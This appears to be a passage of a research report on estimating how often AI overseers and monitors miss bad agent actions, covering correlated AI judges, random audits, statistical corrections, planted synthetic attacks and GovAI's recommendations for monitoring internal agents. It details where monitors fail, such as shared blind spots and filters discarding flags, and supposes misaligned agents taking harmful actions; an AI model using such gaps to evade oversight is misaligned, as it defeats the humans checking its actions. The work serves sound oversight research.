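Suppose the running example's 200,000 actions come from two departments with different shares of bad actions, and two overseers judge all of them. Each misses 200 of the 1,000 bad actions. If their misses are independent, they have about 40 in common and the Hui-Walter model finds the correct miss rate. If they have more in common, in the same proportion in both departments, it should produce roughly the following:

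| Misses in common | Estimated miss rate (true rate 20%) | Estimated bad actions (true number 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | 1,000 |
| 80 | 15% | 940 |
| 140 | 7% | 862 |
| 200 | 0% | About 800 |

When both overseers miss a bad action, their decisions are the same as for an acceptable one, so the model counts most of the shared misses as correct decisions. According to Spencer, Vacek showed in 1985 that positive dependence between tests makes them look too accurate in this model.

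Shared false alarms also make the overseers look more accurate, but they inflate the estimated number of bad actions. If the misses are independent but half of each overseer's false alarms concern the same actions, both overseers will flag about 1,000 acceptable actions. The model would then estimate a false alarm rate of 0.4% instead of 1%, and about 2,550 bad actions instead of 1,000.

A third overseer with independent errors does not fix this. If all three miss 20% of bad actions and the first two share 140 misses, the three-overseer model estimates a miss rate of 7% for each of the first two and 20% for the third. A company with two similar AI overseers and one human reviewer could conclude that the human is by far the worst, even though all three miss bad actions at the same rate.

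### AI judges that repeat one another's errors

Different AI judges seem to make many of the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two kinds of AI judge on essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated. Decision models return only a probability for each permitted answer, while large language models (LLMs) reason before they answer. This difference might have led them to make different mistakes.

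For each of two decision models, the researchers took the 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets, 84 errors in all. They then looked at how three LLMs, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, had rated the same items:

| Decision model | LLM verdicts that repeated its error | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 242 of 252 (96.0%) | 50.3%, or about 127 |
| Perplexity's Decider | 218 of 252 (86.5%) | 47.9%, or about 121 |

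The expected figures allow for a shared tendency to mark too harshly, because they are based on how often each LLM gave the same wrong rating to other items with the same criterion and human rating. Replacing the LLMs with more expensive models from the same companies made little difference for Jev. The new models repeated Jev's errors 94.8% of the time.

However, confident errors are an extreme subset of Jev's errors. The LLMs repeated Jev's errors overall 19 to 34 points more often than expected on six datasets and 9 points more often on the seventh. Some of the "errors" may also reflect doubtful human ratings. In the datasets with several raters per item, the raters disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors.

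Rating an essay is different from judging whether an agent's command is dangerous, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, independence looks like a poor default assumption for AI overseers. Taking the median of several judges' verdicts also never gave a statistically clear improvement over the most accurate single judge.

### Missed pneumonia and later fines

Later events can reveal mistakes even if nobody reviews the original decision. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied radiologists who read chest X-rays at American veterans' hospitals. If a radiologist reported no pneumonia and the patient returned within days and was diagnosed with it, they counted a miss. Patients were assigned to radiologists more or less at random, so large differences between radiologists were unlikely to come from differences in their patients.

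Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss it more often. This suggests that they were less skilled, since greater caution alone should have led them to miss fewer cases. An AI overseer that flags more actions than another may likewise let more bad ones through. The count of missed cases leaves out patients who recovered untreated and includes some who became ill after the X-ray, so it is better suited to comparing radiologists than to measuring any one radiologist's miss rate.

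Kanaya and Taylor (2025), in *Using a Special Regressor to Identify Type I and Type II Error*, estimate courts' error rates without deciding whether any particular verdict was wrong. They use a later variable $v$ that is related to whether the defendant was guilty. Among guilty defendants, however, $v$ must be unrelated to whether the court convicted them, and the same must hold among innocent ones. Write $G(v)$ for the share of defendants with a given $v$ who are guilty, $\alpha_1$ for the probability that the court convicts an innocent defendant, and $\alpha_2$ for the probability that it acquits a guilty one. Then

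$$P(\text{convict} \mid v) = \alpha_1 + (1 - \alpha_1 - \alpha_2)\,G(v)$$

If everyone with the highest values of $v$ is guilty, $G(v)$ is 1 for them, so their acquittal rate equals $\alpha_2$. If everyone with the lowest values is innocent, their conviction rate equals $\alpha_1$.

The researchers applied this to 652,746 trials in Virginia's lower courts, where judges decide minor cases without a jury. All the defendants had a previous arrest or conviction. The later variable was the average yearly amount of criminal fines that a defendant received after the trial, since someone with heavy later fines was probably guilty this time too. The estimates vary by race and gender within these ranges:

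| | Traffic offences | Violent offences |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants whom the court acquitted | 18% | 32% to 42% |
| Innocent defendants whom the court convicted | 57% to 70% | 42% to 54% |

The acquittal figures are accurate only if nearly everyone with very high later fines was guilty. As evidence for this, the researchers found that the conviction rate stopped rising at high fines, as it should once $G(v)$ reaches 1. But the conviction rate would also stop rising if $G(v)$ leveled off below 1. Suppose only 90% of the defendants with the highest fines were guilty, and the courts acquitted 5% of guilty defendants and convicted 10% of innocent ones. The acquittal rate in this group would be 13.5%, so the method would estimate the wrongful acquittal rate at 13.5% instead of 5%.

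The method clearly fails at the low end, because many people with no later fines were guilty. The researchers therefore assumed that the conviction rate rises fastest at the level of fines where exactly half the defendants are guilty. They can't verify this assumption, and they warn against giving much weight to the resulting wrongful conviction rates, which they summarise as 40% to 70%.

The estimates are another reason for doubt. For Black men accused of traffic offences, they imply that judges convicted 82% of the guilty and 70% of the innocent, which would mean the evidence had little effect on verdicts. It seems more likely that later fines are a poor guide to guilt. If so, the estimated wrongful acquittal rates may be too high as well.

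A conviction could also change later behaviour, and then $v$ would not depend on guilt alone, as the method requires. To test this, the researchers compared defendants who faced stricter and more lenient judges in one court that assigns judges at random. They estimated that conviction lowered later fines by 0.08 standard deviations, but the standard error was 0.19, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

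Judges might also be more inclined to convict people who will go on to offend, for instance because of how they behave in court. According to the paper, its wrongful acquittal rates would then be upper limits, but its own assumption implies that they would be lower limits. If guilty defendants with the highest later fines are the easiest to convict, wrongful acquittals must be at least as common among other guilty defendants.

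### Reverted code, refunds and later failures

Kanaya and Taylor suggest that their method could work for algorithmic screening. For an AI overseer, a flag corresponds to a conviction, and the miss rate corresponds to $\alpha_2$. If every action that was later followed by a given serious outcome was bad, the share of those actions that the overseer passed estimates its miss rate.

However, the overseer's flags must not stop the actions, because a blocked action has no later outcome. This is the selective labels problem again. A company could record a new overseer's flags for a trial period without acting on them, but only where a bad action would do little damage.

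Even then, each obvious choice of outcome could mislead in both directions:

| Later outcome | Why the miss rate could look too low | Why it could look too high |
|---|---|---|
| Developers revert the code | They look harder at changes that the overseer flagged | They also revert sound code when plans change |
| A customer receives a refund | Customers notice mainly obvious mistakes, which the overseer also catches more easily | The company pays some customers whose complaints are unfounded |
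| The system fails | Failures expose mainly mistakes with dramatic effects | Something else may have caused the failure |

Hiding the flags from developers would solve the first problem in the table. The tendency of later outcomes to reveal obvious mistakes is harder to address. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 bad actions cause outages and the overseer flags 270 of them, so its estimated miss rate is 10%. If it misses 170 of the other 700, its true miss rate is 20%.

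The false alarm rate is easier to estimate for an overseer than for a court, because so few actions are bad. In the running example, the overseer flags 1.4% of all actions. As long as it flags bad actions more often than acceptable ones, its false alarm rate can be at most 1.4%, and establishing this limit requires no later outcomes. The true rate is 1%.

### Asking prisoners

Most convicted people know whether they committed the crime, so researchers can ask them. *Measuring Self-Reported Wrongful Convictions Among Prisoners* (Loeffler, Hyatt and Ridgeway, 2018) anonymously surveyed people entering one state's prisons. The questionnaire asked how involved they had been in the crime behind their latest conviction, and separated claims of innocence from complaints about legal procedure.

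About a third of the prisoners said they had been wrongfully convicted in some sense, but only 8% said they had not committed the crime. Earlier surveys that did not separate these two claims produced figures higher than 8%. Poveda (2001) reports in *Estimating Wrongful Convictions* that 15% of prisoners in RAND Corporation surveys described their convictions as wrongful.

Guilty prisoners may lie even when they answer anonymously. Loeffler and colleagues could not check individual answers against official records without giving up anonymity, so where records existed they compared totals, such as the mix of convictions. For claims that no record could confirm, they used a statistical model to estimate that about 2% of all cases involved false or implausible claims. That left 6% with a consistent and plausible claim of innocence.

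The researchers regard 6% as an upper limit. That is reasonable if innocent prisoners nearly always say they are innocent, but some may not know that they are, perhaps including the Harris County defendants whose supposed drugs turned out not to be drugs. The estimate also leaves out prisoners who did not answer. Counting all of them as innocent would raise it by as much as 8 points, although the researchers saw no sign that response rates had distorted the results this much.

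The 6% is an average across crimes, with rates ranging from 2% for drunk driving to 40% for rape. Many of the rape cases were probably disputes about consent rather than identity, so the 40% is not comparable with the results of the Virginia DNA studies.

A company could similarly ask an AI agent whether each of its past actions was acceptable, and test the answers on actions already known to be acceptable or bad. This method is untested for estimating an overseer's miss rate, and a small error in the assumed rate of false reports can change the estimate a lot. Suppose the agent reports 60% of its bad actions and wrongly reports 0.1% of its acceptable ones. Among the 197,210 actions that the overseer passed, it would report about 120 of the 200 bad ones and 197 acceptable ones. Subtracting the 197 false reports and dividing by 0.6 gives the correct 200. But if the agent wrongly reported 0.15%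 of acceptable actions and the company still assumed 0.1%, the estimate would rise to about 364. The agent may also be more willing to report bad actions that the overseer had already caught than those that nobody has noticed, in which case 60% would be too high for the actions that the overseer passed.

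## Auditing random samples and planting known errors

Most of the methods so far use evidence that arose for other reasons. A company can also produce evidence by rechecking a random sample of the overseer's decisions or by inserting bad items to see whether the overseer catches them. A random audit measures real errors but needs thousands of checks, because missed errors are rare. Planting errors takes far fewer checks, but planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones.

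### Drawing the sample

In a random audit, the company selects decisions at random, with probabilities it sets in advance, and an auditor rechecks them. The auditor can be a person, a panel or a slower and more careful model. Every decision needs some chance of selection, and auditors can't choose which ones they recheck.

The flagged actions need only a modest sample. In the running example, checking 500 of the 2,790 flagged actions would give an estimate of 800 bad ones, give or take about 100. If there were also 200 missed errors, the miss rate would be between 18% and 22%. The passed actions need a much larger sample. A simple random sample of 5,000 would contain about five missed errors, and the estimated total of 200 would have a standard error of 88.

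Checking risky actions more often makes the same budget go further. Suppose a separate model rates how risky each passed action looks, and 180 of the 200 missed errors are among the 10,000 actions it rates highest. The company could divide its 5,000 checks like this:

| Passed actions | Number | Missed errors | Checked | Misses found, on average | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk rating | 10,000 | 180 | 2,000 | 36 | 5 |
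| All others | 187,210 | 20 | 3,000 | 0.3 | 62.4 |

Weighting each miss by the inverse of its chance of selection still gives an estimate of 200 on average, but the standard error falls to 44. A simple random sample would need about 18,000 checks to match that.

The company can put too many of its checks on high-risk actions. If it made 4,900 checks on those and only 100 on the others, a single miss among the 100 would count as 1,872 misses. The estimate would be about 180 in 99 audits out of 100 and above 2,000 in the remaining one, for a standard error of 194.

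Pinterest has used this kind of sampling daily for over a year to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. An item's chance of selection depends on its views multiplied by a risk score, with a small minimum so that no item is left out (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). In three policy areas, the share of violations in the sample was 6 to 11 times what sampling by views alone gave.

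In a simulation, using the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Squaring the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%, but raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the plain score. Making the risk score worse widened the interval by up to 63%, but the estimates stayed correct on average. A company can therefore use a risk score it doesn't fully trust without biasing the estimates.

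### No misses in 3,000 checks

An audit that finds no mistakes does not show that there are none. If a share $s$ of the passed items is bad, the chance of finding no bad items in a random sample of $n$ is $(1-s)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $s$ gives the upper 95% limit, known as the rule of three:

$$s \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no misses in 3,000 checks, the upper limit is 0.1% of the 197,210 passed actions, or 197 missed errors. With 800 bad actions caught, the miss rate could be as high as 197/997, or about 20%. An overseer that misses a fifth of all bad actions could therefore just about produce an audit with no misses.

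Ruling out a miss rate above 5% would take about 14,000 checks with no misses, and ruling out one above 1% would take more than 60,000. An audit that finds misses isn't much more precise. Three misses in 3,000 checks would be consistent with a miss rate anywhere from 5% to 42%.

Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. Thoroughness matters in an audit too. If the auditor recognises only 60% of bad actions, the limit after 3,000 clean checks rises from 0.1% to 0.17%, and the highest plausible miss rate rises from 20% to 29%.

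### When the auditor makes mistakes

Auditors also condemn acceptable items. Let sensitivity be the share of bad items that the auditor recognises, and specificity the share of acceptable items that the auditor clears. If a share $s$ of the items is bad, the share $y$ that the auditor reports as bad is

$$y = \text{sens} \times s + (1 - \text{spec})(1 - s)$$

Solving for $s$ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

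$$s = \frac{y + \text{spec} - 1}{\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1}$$

Suppose 0.1% of passed actions are bad and the auditor has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99. The auditor will correctly flag 0.09% of passed actions and wrongly flag 1.00%, for a total of 1.09%. With the correct sensitivity and specificity, the formula recovers the true 0.1%. But if the company believes the specificity is 0.992, it will estimate that 0.32% of passed actions are bad, which would raise the estimated miss rate from 20% to 44%. If it assumes 0.988, the estimated share of bad actions is negative. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, warn that the formula often yields negative estimates and that it treats the test's accuracy as known when researchers have only estimated it.

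Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the formula to language models that judge other models' answers and add the missing uncertainty. In the notation used here, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{y(1-y)}{n} + (1-s)^2\,\dfrac{\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{m_0} + s^2\,\dfrac{\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m_1}}{(\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1)^2}$$

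where $n$ is the number of audited items, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of known acceptable and known bad items used to test the auditor. When bad items are rare, $s^2$ is close to zero and the last term hardly matters. It may seem natural to test an auditor on known mistakes, but for this purpose nearly all of the test items should be acceptable ones.

Even then, the correction requires a large sample. Measuring a specificity of 0.99 to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 acceptable items, and the estimate of $s$ would still range from about zero to 0.2%.

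Having a more careful reviewer recheck every error the auditor reports takes less work. In a sample of 5,000 passed actions, the auditor would report about 54 errors, of which 50 would be false. Once the reviewer has removed those, the estimate needs correcting only for the auditor's sensitivity, and a wrong value for sensitivity distorts it much less. If the true sensitivity were 0.80 instead of the assumed 0.90, the estimate would be 11% too low.

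Pinterest does something similar. A language model labels its daily sample, and Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of views are violations, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the reported violations false. So when the measured share of violations jumps, they have the model relabel the same items, and they send the most influential ones to experts before accepting the change.

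The auditor's error rates can also vary with the difficulty of the case. In *From Alarms to Probabilities* (2026), a study of alarms from industrial machinery, human reviewers wrongly reported 58% of the normal recordings in an especially hard test set. The study assumed a rate of only 5% to 10% for easily recognised groups of recordings. It corrected each group with its own range, which avoided using an average rate that would have been wrong for most groups.

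Measuring an auditor's consistency can't replace testing it on items with known answers. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short answers against lists of required points. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.52 for both the model's verdicts and the correct ones. In simulations that held the error rate fixed, changing only the set of answers moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. Comparing the model's verdicts with the correct ones showed that it accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so as an auditor it would tend to let mistakes through.

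### Combining many AI judgments with a few trusted ones

Prediction-powered inference uses an AI auditor on every item and trusted reviewers on a random sample. The sample shows how far the AI auditor's average is off, and the estimate subtracts this error:

$$\hat s = \text{share the AI reports among all items} - \text{average of (AI verdict} - \text{trusted verdict) in the sample}$$

Each verdict is 1 for bad and 0 for acceptable. In the running example, an AI auditor with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 would flag 1.09% of the passed actions as bad. It would flag about 33 in the random sample of 3,000, where the trusted reviewers found three bad actions. Its verdicts would therefore average 0.99 percentage points higher than the reviewers' verdicts. Subtracting this difference from 1.09% gives the correct rate of 0.10%.

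The method doesn't require knowing the AI auditor's sensitivity or specificity, and its estimate is right on average however poor that auditor is. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples the estimate is also more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction.

When errors are rare, however, the prediction-powered estimate can be less precise than one that ignores the AI auditor. In the example, its standard error is about 0.18 points, compared with 0.06 for the trusted sample alone. The AI auditor's false reports outnumber the real errors by about ten to one, and how many of them fall into the sample depends largely on chance.

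A refined version, PPI++, avoids this problem by multiplying the AI auditor's contribution by a factor $\lambda$ chosen to minimise the variance. Here the best factor is about 0.08, and the standard error is only 4% lower than with the trusted sample alone. The method helps much more when the outcome is common. For the 2,790 flagged actions, of which 29% are bad, an AI auditor with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 would cut the variance by more than half.

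An AI auditor is more useful for deciding which passed actions people should check. If trusted reviewers checked all 2,150 passed actions that it reported and a random 3,000 of the rest, they would find 180 of the 200 missed errors and have to estimate only the other 20. The standard error of the estimated total would be 36, compared with 86 for a simple random sample of the same size.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) uses a general rule for dividing such a budget. An item's chance of being checked should be proportional to $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, where $m$ is the estimated probability that the item is bad, subject to a minimum chance for every item. In the example, an action that the AI auditor reported should be about 27 times as likely to be checked as one it cleared.

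### Auditor errors that differ between agents

It is tempting to measure an auditor's error rates once and reuse them for every AI system. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go. He had two AI judges mark the answers of two small language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was in fact 4.8 percentage points more accurate:

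| Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points (true lead 4.8) | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| PPI++, separate trusted sample for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction made the error worse, and the true value fell well outside its confidence intervals. Both judges marked Qwen 2.5's answers much more accurately than Gemma 3's. For Gemma 3, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was only 0.09 for one judge and 0.18 for the other, where 0 means the verdicts contain no information. The formula divides by this quantity, so a small value greatly magnifies any mismatch between the models. PPI++ put the correct model ahead but overestimated its lead.

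A shared correction can mislead even when the judges' error rates look similar for both models. On mathematics questions, the judges' accuracy did not differ clearly between the two models, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen 2.5 a clear lead when the models were practically tied. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model with confidence intervals, saying whether the models share a calibration sample, and weakening the conclusion when the judge is poor.

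With agents, the judge's accuracy can depend on what the agent did. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which three AI judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of web-browsing sessions but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. An agent that works in longer sessions would therefore look worse than it is.

They derive the resulting error exactly. Write $s$ for the true share of whatever the judge is looking for, and suppose the correction uses $\text{sens}_0$ and $\text{spec}_0$ when the values for this agent are $\text{sens}$ and $\text{spec}$. The corrected estimate is then off by

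$$\frac{s(\text{sens} - \text{sens}_0) + (1-s)(\text{spec}_0 - \text{spec})}{\text{sens}_0 + \text{spec}_0 - 1}$$

For rare errors, the second term dominates. If the auditor's specificity is 0.99 on the calibration items but 0.985 on a new agent's actions, the formula gives an estimate of 0.66% when the true share is 0.10%.

In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, correcting all their success rates with the same pair of judge error rates left errors of up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Randomly auditing each agent's own sessions kept the average error below 0.3 points. Measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each of 48 kinds of session also worked less well than the audit, because even 4,800 calibration labels left about a fifth of the sessions in categories with too few examples.

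The audited estimate combines a prediction for every item with a correction for the checked ones. Let $\hat m_i$ be the predicted probability that item $i$ is bad, $R_i$ be 1 if the auditor checked it, $\pi_i$ the chance of a check and $Y_i$ the auditor's finding. The estimate is the average of

$$\hat m_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i - \hat m_i)$$

If the prediction is wrong, the second term cancels its error on average, provided that the prediction for an item doesn't use that item's own check. The result therefore depends on the lottery and the trusted reviewers, not on the AI judge. This method seems the right default for comparing AI systems or overseers, although there is still little evidence of how well it works on real agents.

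### Looking at the results every day

Repeated checking is as much of a problem in a continuous audit as with a discovery curve. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 sessions each and recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every session. The interval contained the true rate every time in only 53.5% of the audits. A confidence sequence, which allows for repeated checks, did so in 99.5%.

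The sequence works like a series of bets, one against each possible value of the rate. Each bet starts with a stake of 1, which grows or shrinks with each new result. If the value is true, the bet is fair, and the chance that its stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The interval at any moment contains the values whose stakes are still below 20. Because the 5% limit applies to the whole sequence of results, the company can check the interval as often as it likes and stop whenever it wants.

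The interval is again wider. The bets must also be smaller than the lowest probability of a check, so the interval narrows slowly if the company audits only 1% of some items. The guarantee requires the true rate to stay constant, so the company must start a new sequence for each new version of the overseer or the agent.

### Planted errors

Planted errors are known bad items inserted among the ordinary ones. They measure the miss rate directly, because the company knows how many it planted. If the overseer passes 40 of 200 planted errors, its miss rate on them is 20%, with a 95% interval from 15% to 26%. A simple random audit would need about 28,000 checks of passed actions to reach similar precision.

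Planted errors contain no information about how common real errors are, but the overseer's ordinary flags can supply the rest. If it caught $C$ real bad items and its miss rate is $\mu$, it missed about

$$\frac{\mu C}{1 - \mu}$$

of them. With 800 caught and a miss rate of 20%, this gives the correct 200. If the overseer missed only 10% of the planted errors because they were too easy, the company would estimate 89.

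Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, collected the figures needed for such a calculation. They built a checker from GPT-5 to find objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas. To test it, they made three copies of each of five papers that team members had co-written and inserted six mistakes into every copy. The checker found 60% of the 90 planted mistakes, including 67% of the mathematical ones and 54% of the wrong cross-references. Human reviewers confirmed 263 (83%) of 316 mistakes that it had reported in 60 other papers.

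Across 2,500 papers, the checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. If 83% of these are real and the checker finds 60% of all mistakes, the average paper contains about 6.5. The 60% is the least reliable figure because it comes from planted mistakes, which may not resemble those that authors and referees missed. If the checker finds only 40% of the mistakes they missed, the average is 9.7.

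### Why the results may not carry over

A planted error only has to look plausible to the person who wrote it, so it may be easier to catch than a real missed error, which has already survived previous checks. As noted earlier, Anthropic's auto mode classifier did much better on synthetic attacks than on real dangerous actions.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports a similar gap in tests of AI judges on clinical notes. The study measured how often a judge gave a flawed text a lower score than its corrected version, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.5. The best of eight basic designs scored 0.939 on errors the researchers had constructed by adding or altering facts, but 0.827 on errors from a separate collection labelled by physicians. The judge had a transcript of the consultation only in the first test, so the use of constructed errors may explain only part of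 the drop.

The kind of error mattered more. When the researchers removed a fact from a note instead of adding or altering one, the same judge scored only 0.634. Published audits by people found that omissions make up 54% to 86% of errors in AI-written notes. A test that planted only false statements would have missed the judge's main weakness.

Omissions are also harder to plant. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a note, 44% failed the study's checks, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. A test can therefore overrepresent the errors that are easiest to plant.

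One remedy is to measure the miss rate separately for each kind of error and weight the results by how common each kind is among real errors. If an overseer misses 10% of obvious errors and 60% of subtle ones, a planted set with 80% obvious errors gives a miss rate of 20%. If only half of the real errors are obvious, the true rate is 35%. This method requires an estimate of the real mix, and the errors the overseer caught are a biased source for it. Even a small random audit can help by showing what kinds of errors get through.

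### GovAI's recommendations

OpenAI and Anthropic test the monitors that review their internal AI agents by planting synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing harmful actions that a misaligned model might take. The monitors check transcripts after the agents have acted and flag suspicious ones for human review. GovAI concluded that outsiders cannot judge from the published results how well either company's monitoring works. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but later filters can discard flagged transcripts, and it does not report how many reach a person. OpenAI compares its monitoring with employees' reports, but employees may notice only obvious cases.

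GovAI recommends that companies:

- report what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment;
- report what fraction of synthetic attacks the monitoring system sends to human review;
- report what fraction of those the reviewers escalate;
- report how long it takes to detect an attack; and
- make synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks they are meant to represent.

The first three figures matter because losses at each stage multiply. Suppose a company monitors 80% of its agents' outputs, the monitor flags 90% of attacks, later filters keep 80% of those, and reviewers escalate 70% of what they see. The company would catch

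$$0.80 \times 0.90 \times 0.80 \times 0.70 \approx 40\%$$

of attacks, although the monitor's own miss rate is only 10%. The last recommendation is the hardest to follow, since nobody has a large collection of real attacks by misaligned models to compare with.

### Twelve days without an alert

Planted errors are especially useful for an overseer that rarely raises an alarm. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes an automated observer for a personal assistant whose silent failures Wu had studied earlier. The observer reads the assistant's output each day and looks for internal errors that have turned into fluent but false text. Five fixed rules check the output first, and a language model examines anything they flag.

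The observer raised no alerts in its first 12 observed days with the power to raise them. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, so with no alerts it is zero divided by zero. Wu had committed in advance to reporting precision as undefined in this case, and did so.

The observer raised no alerts during the 12 days or the 26-day trial before them, so the rule of three puts false alarms on at most about 8% of days. The lack of alerts is almost no evidence about the miss rate, because an observer that catches every failure and one that catches none would both stay silent if no failures occurred. Nobody else found a failure of the relevant kind during the 12 days either.

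Tests with known failures were more informative. The fixed rules caught all six examples of patterns they had been designed for and none of four new ones. Of 24 past incidents, 16 had left no trace in the text that the observer reads, so it could not have caught them however good its rules were.

Known errors can also show whether an overseer's findings have any effect. On the day the alerts went live, the observer's findings were supposed to lower the assistant's quality score, but the program added them only after it had prepared the text used for scoring. The findings were wrongly reported as counting toward the score. A code review found the fault within a day. A planted error would also have exposed it, but only if it was sent through the whole system rather than used to test the rules alone.

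### The methods compared

| Method | What it estimates | Main assumption | Likely direction of bias | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting known mistakes | Missed errors | Every mistake has surfaced | Too low | Almost none |
| Survival analysis | Share of decisions whose mistakes would eventually surface | The end of scrutiny is unrelated to mistakes, and follow-up is long enough | Usually too low | Detailed records and years of waiting |
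| Counting mistakes within a fixed window | Ratio of two overseers' missed errors | Both overseers' misses are equally likely to surface | Each rate too low, but the ratio about right | Random assignment and very many decisions |
| Capture-recapture | Mistakes that the searches could have found | The searches are independent | Usually too low; too high with specialised searches or false reports | Two or more separate searches |
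| Weighting selective checks | Missed errors among items with some chance of a check | The chances of a check are known | Either way | Little beyond good records |
| Latent-class models | Miss and false alarm rates | Overseers err independently | Miss rate too low when they share misses | Several overseers judging the same items |
| Later outcomes | Miss rate among items followed by a serious outcome | Only bad items have that outcome, and they are typical | Either way | A trial period without acting on flags |
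| Random audit | Error share among passed items | The auditor is right | Too low if the auditor overlooks errors, too high if it condemns acceptable items | Thousands of careful checks |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | Error share, using an imperfect auditor | The auditor's error rates are known and apply to these items | Either way, and large when errors are rare | Tens of thousands of known acceptable items |
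| Prediction-powered inference | Error share, using AI and trusted judgments | The trusted sample is random and its verdicts are right | None from the AI auditor's mistakes | AI checks of everything plus a trusted sample |
| Planted errors | Miss rate on the planted kinds of error | Planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones | Often too low | A few hundred realistic items |
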